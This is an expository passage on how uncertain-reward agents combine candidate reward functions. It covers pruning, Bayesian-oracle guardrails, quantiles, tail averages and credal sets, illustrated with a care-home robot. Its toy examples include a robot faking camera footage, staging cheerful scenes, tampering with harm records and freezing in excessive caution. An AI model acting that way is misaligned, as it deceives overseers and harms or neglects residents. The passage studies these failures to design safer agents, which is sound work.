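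Weirich explores an alternative proposed by the statistician I. J. Good, which accepts any option that maximises expected utility under at least one assignment in the set. One candidate is then enough to make an action acceptable, and no single candidate can rule an action out. R3 would make Tidy acceptable without ruling out Help, but R2 would make Stage acceptable, even though that policy leaves residents worse off. Weirich responds to such worries about caution by counting risk as part of each option's outcome. That makes risky options less attractive under every assignment, but someone would have to decide how much the risk of staging scenes should count.

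The β-mass set is the smallest set of most probable candidates that covers a share β of the posterior probability. To construct it, designers rank the candidates so that their plausibilities satisfy *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ …, and keep the first *k*, where *k* is the smallest number for which

$$w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k \ \ge\ \beta$$

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that uses a set of this kind. In the care home, R1 and R2 together have 98% of the plausibility, so a 95% set leaves out R3 and a 99% set includes it.

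The next table shows which policy the robot picks at different thresholds. The ratio cut-off applies to each candidate's plausibility divided by that of the most plausible candidate. The last column swaps the plausibilities of R1 and R2, because Armstrong suspects that the video reading fits the data better.

| Ratio cut-off | Share β | Candidates kept | Choice if R1 has 0.60 and R2 has 0.38 | Choice if R1 has 0.38 and R2 has 0.60 |
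|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/30 | Above 0.98 | All three | Tidy | Tidy |
| 1/30 to 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.98 | R1 and R2 | Help | Help |
| Above 0.63 | Up to 0.60 | Most plausible only | Help | Stage |

The robot tidies if it prunes too few candidates, and may stage cheerful scenes if it prunes so many that it relies on a single one. The safe range of pruning is wide in this example because R3 is much less plausible than the other two candidates.

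### Searching for a cautious but plausible hypothesis

These thresholds do not depend on how bad an action would be under each candidate. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider both how plausible each hypothesis is and how dangerous an action would be under that hypothesis. They want a guardrail that rejects an agent's proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. Their hypotheses are whole theories of how the world behaves and what counts as harm.

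In one analogy, a committee of wise people includes one member who has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the others outvote that person, the average estimate can miss a real danger. The highest estimate is never below the correct one, but some members are less credible than others.

Their first method searches, for each proposed action *x*, for the theory τ with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm:

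$$\tilde\tau \in \arg\max_\tau\ P(\tau \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

Here *D* is the data. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the selected theory τ̃. By then, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. The selected theory's product of posterior probability and probability of harm is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

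The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the theories can be listed one by one, and that no two are identical. The true theory must also be on the list with a prior above zero. The theorem gives no bound on how many observations are enough.

An implausible candidate can still be selected when its plausibility is multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts. Suppose that the probability of harm from helping is 1% under R1, 2% under R2 and 90% under R3. Multiplying each by the candidate's plausibility gives 0.006, 0.0076 and 0.018, so the search selects R3 and the guardrail uses its estimate of 90%. R3 would stop being selected only if its plausibility fell below about 0.8%. If an action looks very safe under the plausible candidates, a far-fetched one can easily have the largest product.

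#### A bound for changing data

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are not independent draws from one distribution. For this case, Bengio and colleagues bound the posterior of the true theory using its prior probability, *P*(*i*\*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ*P*(*i*\*). This holds because, if the data come from the true theory, the expected value of one divided by its posterior never rises. The probability that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The researchers compare it to a share price that offers no expected profit.

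Dividing the largest product from the first method by δ*P*(*i*\*) gives one bound, but it is often useless. If the true theory had a prior of 0.1 and δ were 0.05, the bound for helping in the care home would be 0.018/0.005 = 3.6, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1.

A stronger bound comes from pruning. Rank the theories by posterior probability, as for the β-mass set, but keep the *n*th theory only if

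$$w_n \ \ge\ \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

If α is below δ*P*(*i*\*), the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it is in the set, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

In the care home, the designers must set α above 0.02 to remove R3. If R1 is correct and had a prior of one third, the guarantee then requires δ to be above 0.06, so the designers would have to accept a chance of more than 6% that the guarantee fails. To limit that chance to 1%, they would have to set α below about 0.0033, and R3 would stay in the set until its plausibility fell below α.

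#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten options, similar to a row of slot machines. Each option has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average payoff is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists and learns from the payoffs. If a payoff exceeds a limit, an explosion ends the episode, so pursuing high payoffs is dangerous.

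The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 choices each. A guardrail blocked any option whose estimated probability of explosion was above a set level. If it blocked all ten options, the episode ended. The researchers also tried a guardrail based on the average probability across all theories, and one that used the true list, which would not normally be available.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions but also little reward, even when the permitted risk was fairly high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more reward as a result, though early explosions began to reduce it at the highest permitted risk. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to those from the average. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as cautious as the one with a low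 α.

This paralysis comes from pruning too little, and designers who want the guarantee have a reason to prune less. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. In the experiment, the estimates for larger values of α were at least as high as the true probabilities much more often than the theorem guarantees, but designers who chose a larger α for this reason would be relying on the experiment rather than the guarantee.

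Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theories could fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

### What evidence from familiar situations cannot remove

Bayes' rule shows why such theories survive. For any two candidates, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is

$$\frac{P(R_j \mid D)}{P(R_i \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_j)}{P(R_i)} \times \frac{P(D \mid R_j)}{P(D \mid R_i)}$$

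Candidates that fit the data equally well give it the same probability, so the last fraction is 1 and the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio. Suppose that R4 agrees with R1 until the care home opens a new wing, then gives every situation in that wing the opposite of R1's reward. A million observations from the old building would leave R4 as plausible relative to R1 as it was at the start. When the wing opens, R4 gives the robot a reason to do nothing there.

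A cut-off on likelihood alone cannot remove R4 before then, even at the strictest setting, *c* = 1. A cut-off on plausibility can, but only if R4 started with a low prior. A simplicity prior, which is a common choice, halves a candidate's prior for each extra bit needed to describe it. If describing the reversal and its trigger takes ten extra bits, R4 has 1/1,024 of R1's plausibility, and a cut-off of one tenth removes it. This supports Armstrong's advice to basically ignore such reversals. However, the same prior would favour the video reading over the intended reward if the former were simpler to describe.

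The convergence theorems rule out this problem by assumption. Epstein and Schneider assume that a single value fits the data best, which fails in their urn example if exactly half the draws are black. The first theorem by Bengio and colleagues assumes that every theory gives a different distribution over observations.

Bengio and colleagues' second theorem allows for theories that fit equally well, and they give an example that matters for safety. The harm variable indicates whether harm has occurred under one theory, and whether someone has recorded harm under another. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative plausibility does not change. If the records fail, the agent sees the false records, so the evidence tends to favour the theory about records even when the other one is correct.

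The cautious response here is to keep both theories. With a low enough α, the set very probably contains both until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the correct theory, the agent has a reason not to tamper. A stricter threshold might remove that protection.

### A reversed planner with a reversed reward

R4 makes a different prediction once someone opens the new wing, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe an inverse that no observation of human behaviour can separate from the original. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*).

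For any planner *p*, they define a reversed planner −*p*, which does with each reward what *p* would do with its negative. Applying the reversed planner to the reversed reward cancels out:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

A resident who always refuses tea may dislike it and act sensibly, or she may love it and consistently do the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations give the same probability to everything she does, including what she says about tea, so watching her in more situations doesn't help distinguish them.

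A simplicity prior doesn't separate the two explanations either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a short addition to the program, so the lengths are close. If the addition took three bits, the reversed pair would have 1/8 of the original's prior and survive a cut-off of one tenth. If the addition took four bits, the pair would have 1/16 of the original's prior and be removed. So a difference of one bit could determine whether an exact inverse stays in the set and leaves the robot waiting.

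Other explanations may be simpler still. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour. In another, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a suitable programming language, such explanations are close to the simplest possible. A reasonable account of a person is probably longer, because it has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, pruning by simplicity could discard the intended reward and keep explanations that are useless for learning what people want.

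The paper acknowledges that program length depends on the language, which limits this argument. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the single character "0". Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a reasonable language should express simple operations such as double negation briefly, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also conjecture, rather than prove, that the reasonable explanation is longer, and support this with informal arguments.

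Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's preferences and often agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as they call them, include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A designer who assumed that only one person in a thousand consistently acts against their own preferences would consider the reversed explanation about 1/1,000 as plausible as the original. The assumption, rather than any data, would then put the reversed explanation below a cut-off of one tenth.

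This seems a reasonable assumption to build into a care-home robot, but finer judgements are harder to agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational. They also think it is too strong to assume that people are rational apart from random errors, since many human errors are systematic. They see promise in starting from that assumption and letting a flexible model of the planner adapt to the behaviour.

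### Splitting one hypothesis into near-copies

Whether a hypothesis passes a plausibility threshold depends on how designers divide the hypotheses. Suppose they replace R1 with several near-copies that differ only in details such as whether contentment counts slightly more at 3.00 p.m. than at 3.05 p.m. The copies lead to the same policies and split R1's plausibility of 0.60 equally, so each is less plausible than R1 was.

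| Copies of R1 | Plausibility of each | Kept by a ratio cut-off of one tenth | Choice | Kept by a 95% set | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | R1 and R2 | Help | R1 and R2 | Help |
| 16 | 0.0375 | R2 only | Stage | All copies of R1, and R2 | Help |
| 60 | 0.01 | R2 only | Stage | 55 copies of R1, R2 and R3 | Tidy |

With 16 copies of the intended reward, R2 becomes the most plausible single candidate, at 0.38. The ratio cut-off is then 0.038, which is just high enough to remove every copy. So the robot stages cheerful scenes, even though the designers still give the intended reward a total plausibility of 60%.

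The 95% set can't lose the intended reward in this way, because the candidates it leaves out have a combined plausibility of at most 5%. But with 60 copies, R3 is more plausible than any single copy, so it enters the set before they do and can block the agent again.

The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues weakens too, because it depends on the prior of the one theory that is exactly right. If R1 has a prior of one third and designers split it into 16 copies, each copy has a prior of 1/48. To keep δ at 0.06, they must lower α from just under 0.02 to just under 0.00125, which keeps many more implausible theories in the set. In the bandit game, some of the 1,024 lists implied the same payoffs as one another for all ten options, so the set already contained exact duplicates.

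A cut-off on likelihood doesn't have this problem, because each copy fits the data about as well as the original. But it can't remove a candidate that fits the data as well as the others do, which is the main reason for bringing in the prior. Designers could instead merge similar candidates and add up their plausibilities before pruning. They would have to compare candidates across all the policies the agent might follow, including policies for new situations. If they compared them only in the old building, they would merge R1 with R4, even though R4 reverses in the new wing.

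### Pruning the candidate that is right about a danger

An implausible veto is sometimes correct. Suppose the robot could also Lift residents out of bed without waiting for a nurse, which residents like. R5 is the same as R1, except that it penalises falls as a serious harm. Nobody falls in the training videos, so R5 fits the data as well as R1 does, and its plausibility depends on its prior.

| Policy | R1 (0.58) | R2 (0.37) | R5 (0.03) | R3 (0.02) | Lowest, R1 and R2 only | Lowest without R3 | Weighted average |
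|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 6 | 5 | 6 | −4 | 5 | 5 | 5.43 |
| Lift | 8 | 7 | −100 | −5 | 7 | −100 | 4.13 |

A ratio cut-off of one tenth and a 95% set each remove both R3 and R5. The robot then lifts residents, because Lift has the higher minimum reward under the two remaining candidates. The designers want to remove R3 and keep R5, which would require a threshold between their plausibilities of 0.02 and 0.03. If R3 were slightly more plausible than R5, no threshold could remove R3 without also removing R5.

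In this example, even the plausibility-weighted average is safer than pruning. The average gives R5 a weight of only 0.03, but a loss of 100 is large enough to make Lift worse than Help. Pruning gives R5 no weight, however large the loss. If no policy can lose more than *M* under any candidate, pruning a share 1 − β of the plausibility ignores an expected loss of at most (1 − β)*M*. With β at 0.95 and *M* at 100, that limit is 5, as much as Help guarantees under R1 and R2. If losses are unlimited, no β below 1 limits the expected loss that pruning ignores.

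The bandit game gives some evidence that these errors occur where they matter most. Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes to test the estimates' accuracy, with an agent that chose at random and no explosions or blocked options. With a large α, and therefore a small set of theories, the guardrail still overestimated the probability of harm for most options. But it usually underestimated the danger of options with a true explosion probability of 50%, and most of the overestimates were for safer options.

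## Trimmed minima, quantiles and tail averages

When designers prune a candidate, they remove it for every action. They can instead keep all the candidates and change how the agent combines their scores. For each policy, the agent could ignore the lowest few scores, or it could average them instead of using only the lowest. A candidate with an extreme score affects trimming and averaging very differently.

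### Formulas and procedures

To calculate a trimmed minimum by count, the agent sorts a policy's gains from lowest to highest, discards the first *k* and takes the lowest that remains. If *G*₍ⱼ₎(π) is the *j*th lowest gain, then

$$T_k(\pi) = G_{(k+1)}(\pi)$$

To trim by mass, the agent discards gains in the same order, but stops before the discarded candidates' total plausibility exceeds a limit ε. The lowest remaining gain is the ε-quantile:

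$$Q_\varepsilon(\pi) = \max\Big\{x:\ \sum_{i:\,G_i(\pi)\,\ge\, x} w_i \ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\Big\}$$

The ε-quantile of a policy's gain is the highest gain that the policy reaches with probability at least 1 − ε. Under the quantile criterion, also called the percentile criterion, an agent picks the policy with the highest ε-quantile. Banks call the same quantity, with the sign reversed, value at risk.

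The tail average uses the scores that trimming throws away. The agent takes the lowest gains until their total plausibility reaches ε, counting only part of the last candidate if necessary, and averages them by plausibility. In finance this is conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall. It also has a formula that needs no sorting:

$$A_\varepsilon(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\Big[\sigma - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_i w_i \max\big(0,\ \sigma - G_i(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

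The quantile is an optimal σ, so the formula gives the quantile minus a penalty for gains below it. At ε = 1, the tail average is the plausibility-weighted average. If ε is no larger than the worst candidate's plausibility, the tail average is the plain minimum. The tail average is also the lowest weighted average possible when no candidate's weight may exceed 1/ε times its plausibility.

### Resisting extreme scores is different from being cautious

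Suppose that 99 equally plausible candidates give a policy a gain of 1 and one more gives it −1,000.

| Rule | Score | Score if −1,000 becomes −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −1,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Minimum after dropping one score | 1 | 1 |
| 5% quantile | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −199.2 | −199,999.2 |
| Average of all 100 | −9.01 | −9,999.01 |

The trimmed minimum and the quantile ignore the extreme candidate, however low its score. The tail average gives that candidate 20 times as much weight as the ordinary average does. If designers replaced the minimum with a tail average to remove the extreme candidate's veto, the agent could easily still do nothing.

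In the care home, the 5% tail average does remove the veto. The worst 5% for Help consists of 2% from R3, at −4, and 3% from R2, at 5, which average 1.4. Tidy scores 0.8, so the robot helps. But if R3's values were scaled up by more than a third, the robot would tidy, and if they were roughly doubled, Help would score worse than waiting.

An exact inverse is no longer certain to stop the agent either. Suppose the only candidates are *R* and −*R*, and the inverse has a plausibility *w* of at most ε. A policy that gains *g* under *R* then has a tail average of

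$$\frac{-w\,g + (\varepsilon - w)\,g}{\varepsilon} = g\left(1 - \frac{2w}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With a 5% tail, the agent acts as long as the inverse's plausibility is below 2.5%. Multiplying the inverse by 100 would lower that threshold to about 0.05%.

### Trimming can ignore the most plausible candidate

Suppose the robot could also Fake its results by feeding the camera old footage of cheerful residents while it neglects the real ones. This loses 8 under R1, the intended reward, but gains 12 under R2 and 7 under R3.

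| Policy | R1 (0.60) | R2 (0.38) | R3 (0.02) | Lowest | Lowest after dropping one score | Lowest after dropping up to 5% of mass | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Help | 6 | 5 | −4 | −4 | 5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Stage | −3 | 12 | −6 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −4.2 |
| Fake | −8 | 12 | 7 | −8 | 7 | −8 | −8 |

If the robot drops the lowest score for each policy, it fakes the footage. It ignores R3 when it scores Help and R1 when it scores Fake, even though R1 has 60% of the plausibility. Trimming by mass prevents this, because R1's share is above the 5% limit. R3's share is within the limit, so the robot ignores R3's low score for Help and chooses to help.

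We can also describe trimming by count as a kind of pruning in which the agent chooses what to prune. If *S* is the set of discarded candidates,

$$\max_\pi T_k(\pi) = \max_{|S|=k}\ \max_\pi\ \min_{i\notin S} G_i(\pi)$$

In the care home, removing R2 would guarantee a gain of 0.5, removing R3 would guarantee 5 and removing R1 would guarantee 7. The robot therefore acts as if its designers had removed R1. The more actions an agent has, the more likely one of them is to do very well under every candidate except the one that matters.

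Near-copies are also a problem for trimming by count. If the set contained two copies of R3, dropping one score would still leave the other copy to block the agent. Trimming by mass avoids this because splitting a candidate into copies doesn't change their total plausibility.

Trimming by mass can still discard a correct warning. In the earlier example with Lift, a 5% limit is just enough to discard the scores from both R3 and R5, the candidate that penalises falls, so the robot lifts residents, as it did after pruning. The average of the worst 5% includes R5's score of −100. This average is −62 for Lift and 1.4 for Help, so a robot that used it would choose Help instead.

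### Outliers and subadditivity

Quantiles also cause a problem when the agent combines several actions. Suppose there are 25 equally plausible candidates and 25 optional tasks. Each task gains 1 under 24 of the candidates and loses 30 under the remaining one, which is different for every task. Each candidate has a plausibility of 4%, so the 5% quantile of each task is 1 and the agent approves them all. But doing all 25 gains 24 and loses 30 under every candidate, for a total of −6. Each task has a 5% tail average of −23.8, so an agent using that rule would refuse all of them.

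A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of two positions held together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. Tail averages have this property, unlike quantiles, so tasks that are acceptable separately under a tail average are also acceptable together.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, show that subadditivity conflicts with resistance to outliers. They call an estimate of risk robust if a small change in the distribution of losses only slightly changes the distribution of the estimate. The proof concerns risk measures that are weighted averages of quantiles, with a weight φ(*u*) on the *u*-quantile, where low *u* means bad outcomes. Such a measure is subadditive only if φ never increases as outcomes get better. Its estimate from raw data is robust only if φ is zero near both extremes. A weight that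 starts at zero and never increases is zero everywhere, so no measure of this kind can be subadditive and also have a robust estimate.

Their opening example uses 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, with data from the bank Société Générale. At the 1% level, the quantile is a loss of $8.887 million and the tail average a loss of $9.291 million. Adding one scenario with a loss of $20 million would raise the tail average by about 12%. The quantile would rise by less than 5%, however large the new loss.

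One compromise is to discard the most extreme outcomes and average the next worst. Cont and colleagues show that such an interval average is robust, but it isn't subadditive. The discarded share must also cover the extreme candidate's full weight. With the 100 candidates above, averaging from the 1st to the 5th percentile gives 1. If the agent discarded only the lowest 0.5%, half the weight of the extreme candidate would remain, and the average up to the 5th percentile would be about −110. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) studies how the two percentile limits affect estimates from contaminated data.

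Cont and colleagues favour robustness and cite research finding that quantiles are subadditive in most practical applications. They acknowledge that robustness against every possible change is a demanding standard, which even the ordinary sample mean fails. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that this standard does not suit risk measurement and propose an index of how robust a measure is.

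The case for quantiles is weaker for an agent, which searches for the policy with the best score, than for a bank that only wants to measure the risk of a portfolio it already holds. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* finds that, in many simple optimisation problems, quantiles generally lead to solutions that are not robust, while tail averages generally lead to robust ones. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) shows that robust risk measures always generate pathological financial positions, which it calls "Good Deals". Similarly, an agent that maximises a 5% quantile would choose a policy that gains 8 under 95% of the plausibility and loses a million under the rest over one that gains 5 under every candidate.

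### Finding the best policy

Quantiles are also hard to optimise. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two of the 25 tasks, each with a quantile of 1, two candidates give it an expected loss of 14.5. Together they have a plausibility of 8%, so the agent cannot discard both, and the quantile drops to −14.5. A search that moves gradually from one good policy to another may therefore have to pass through much worse ones. This can't happen with a tail average, because a random choice between two policies never scores below the average of their scores.

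Delage and Mannor (2010) study the percentile criterion in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Later papers cite their work for the result that optimising this criterion is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with problem size. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) therefore looks for an approximate solution, using a worst case over a set of models.

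Trimming by count is difficult for the same reason. There are about 75 million ways to discard five candidates out of 100, and each leaves a different maxmin problem. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they fit a model to all but the worst *k* data points. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes a formulation that uses a yes-or-no variable for whether to discard each point. Solvers often begin by letting such variables take fractional values. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the classical version of this approach gives extremely weak bounds for trimming.

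The tail average avoids the search over subsets. Let *u* list how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later time counting for less. Every gain is a linear function of *u*, so the agent can solve

$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \sigma - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge \sigma - G_i(u),\quad z_i \ge 0$$

while requiring *u* to be a pattern of behaviour that some policy could produce. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

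The policy that maximises a tail average may be a lottery over actions. In the care home, the best 5% tail average comes from choosing Help with probability 20/21 and Fake with probability 1/21. This scores 1.81, compared with 1.4 for Help alone, because Fake gains under R3, which offsets some of Help's loss. The robot would neglect residents about 5% of the time to hedge against a candidate with 2% plausibility.

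### Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied this linear programme to uncertain rewards. Their method, BROIL, samples candidate rewards from a prior or from a posterior based on demonstrations. It then maximises a mixture of the average and the tail average:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)] + (1-\lambda)\,A_\varepsilon(\pi)$$

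At λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. Brown and colleagues include the average because planning only for unlikely events can make an agent far too cautious. A self-driving car, for example, might never merge onto a busy motorway. The formula works with either total rewards or gains over the demonstrator.

In their first experiment, a factory can replace a machine's parts or do nothing as the machine ages through four stages. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions and used a 1% tail, so the tail average depended on the worst 20. At λ = 1 the agent never replaced parts. At λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values gave up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the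 tail.

The second experiment is closer to the care home. An agent watched one demonstration in a small grid world with red and white squares. The demonstrator stayed on white squares, but this didn't show how bad the red ones were or what to do in the top right corner. The researchers drew 2,000 candidates from the posterior and used a 5% tail. When BROIL measured gains over the demonstrator and λ was 0, it avoided red squares completely. As λ increased, it became more willing to take a short cut through them.

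Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), a maxmin method from 2008. LPAL originally required designers to know whether each feature was good or bad. Brown and colleagues removed this requirement and allowed every set of feature weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For each set of weights allowed, its negative is also allowed, so no policy can have a worst-case gain above 0. The best LPAL can do is match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly. In the experiment, it avoided red squares but moved so randomly that it didn't always reach the exit quickly.

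BROIL did better than LPAL in both expected reward and tail average. This is some evidence that plausibility weights can prevent a reward and its inverse from tying the agent to its baseline. However, the original LPAL excludes inverses, so part of its poor performance here comes from including them. The researchers also scaled every sampled reward to the same length, which removed the problem of units.

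The linear programme was fast enough for moderately large problems, taking an average of 119 seconds on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 squares. Finding the posterior is harder, because the usual method solves a new planning problem for each sampled reward. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, since it protects only against the uncertainty represented in the samples.

Later work removed some of these limits. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) optimises the same mixture by adjusting the policy in small steps, so it can handle continuous movements and environments whose dynamics the agent doesn't know. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the tail average over a posterior that covers both the rewards and how the world responds to actions. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted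 Human Feedback* (2026) considers the case where some of the human feedback is corrupt.

### Discarding outliers before taking the worst case

Researchers have tested combining trimming with tail averages most directly on training data. In distributionally robust optimisation, a model trains on the least favourable mixture of its examples, so that it also works for small groups of people. One version minimises the average loss over the share of examples with the highest loss. A mislabelled example also tends to have a high loss, so it can dominate this tail just as R3 can dominate the tail for Help.

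*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Models trained on the tail performed worse than models trained on the average, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, after which training on the tail worked well and was stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the results of training on the tail deteriorated sharply again, while those of ordinary training hardly changed.

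The DORO method sorts the losses in each batch of examples, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. In the care home with Lift and R5, the robot would similarly discard the lowest-scoring 2% of the plausibility and average the next 5%. Help would then score 5 and Lift −19.2, so the robot would help residents without lifting them. R3 would have no effect on Help's score, whatever its units. But if the robot discarded 5% first, it would discard both objections to lifting, and Lift would beat Help by 7 to 5.

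The following table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the model sorts by whether the person has blond hair, and CivilComments-Wilds contains online comments that may be toxic.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tail average | Tail average with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
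| CivilComments-Wilds | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO had the best result on all three datasets, although on CivilComments-Wilds its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the plain tail average. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy during training fell from 21.5 to 16.8 percentage points.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes this kind of filtering as an additional "optimistic" layer. The filter discards the examples that the current model handles worst, so the discarded examples can change throughout training, much as the discarded candidate changes from Help to Fake. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, note that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to get close to the best solution. For a different method, they prove an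 error bound that grows with the square root of the corrupted share of the data. Their result covers only a class of models in which the loss depends on a weighted sum of the inputs.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the approach to models that predict how long patients will survive. Standard losses for these models compare patients with one another, so the algorithm can't sort individual losses and discard the highest. Instead, it gradually adjusts each patient's weight. Kim and colleagues report much better results for the worst group on two medical benchmarks.

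The right amount to discard depends on how common the outliers are. With the tail share fixed at 20%, Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose and then fell as they discarded more data, peaking at 0.5%. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so discarding more than that could remove every example of the group the method was meant to protect.

Zhai and colleagues chose their settings using validation data that identified each person's groups. None of the selection methods they tried without those labels was satisfactory. For an agent with uncertain rewards, the equivalent of a group label would be knowing whether a low score comes from a mistaken candidate, like R3, or from one that is right about a danger, like R5.

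## Credal sets that weight candidates by plausibility

Pruning and trimming ignore some low scores completely, so they can lose R5's warning about falls along with R3's objection to helping. Designers can instead keep every score and limit the weight that an implausible candidate can receive. The tail average does this. It belongs to a family of rules that use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the candidates. The agent works out a policy's average gain under each distribution in the set *C* and takes the lowest:

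$$\min_{q\in C}\ \sum_i q_i\,G_i(\pi)$$

A policy's score is its average value across the candidate rewards, weighted by the distribution *q* in *C* that makes this average lowest. If *C* contains every distribution, all the weight goes on the worst candidate, and the score is the plain minimum. If *C* contains only the plausibilities, the score is the plausibility-weighted average. Between these extremes, *C* determines how much weight any one candidate can get.

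### Caps on a candidate's weight

The tail average over the worst share α caps each candidate's weight at 1/α times its plausibility. ε-contamination lets the adversary place a share ε of the weight anywhere and distributes the rest in proportion to plausibility. The table gives the largest weight the adversary can put on a candidate of plausibility *p* under each rule.

| Rule | Largest weight | For R3 (*p* = 0.02) | For *p* = one in a million |
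|---|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail average, α = 0.1 | *p*/α, at most 1 | 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | (1 − ε)*p* + ε | 0.118 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | *p* | 0.02 | 0.000001 |

In the care home with α = 0.1, the adversary gives R3 its maximum of 0.2 and puts the remaining 0.8 on R2, the next worst candidate for Help. Help scores 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 5 = 3.2 and Tidy scores 0.9, so the robot helps. It also helps with ε = 0.1, where Help scores 0.9 × 5.42 + 0.1 × (−4) = 4.48 and Tidy scores 0.94.

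Both rules also handle the example with Lift, where R5 has a plausibility of 0.03 and scores lifting at −100. Lift gets −27.5 from the tail average and −6.3 from ε-contamination, so the robot helps residents without lifting them. This result still depends on the units, because it requires R5's loss to be much larger than R3's. If R3 is multiplied by ten, Help's tail average falls to −4 and the robot tidies instead.

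The general test for paralysis still applies, but only to distributions inside the credal set. If the agent may randomise and the set is closed and convex, as all those in the table are, the baseline is a best choice exactly when some distribution in the set gives no policy a positive average gain. In the version of the care home where Tidy loses 0.5 under R3, such a distribution has to give R3 at least 2/3 of the weight. A tail average rules that out for any α above 0.03, and ε-contamination rules it out for any ε below about 0.66. If the candidates are a reward and its exact inverse, the distribution has to put half the weight on the inverse, so any cap on that weight below one half prevents paralysis.

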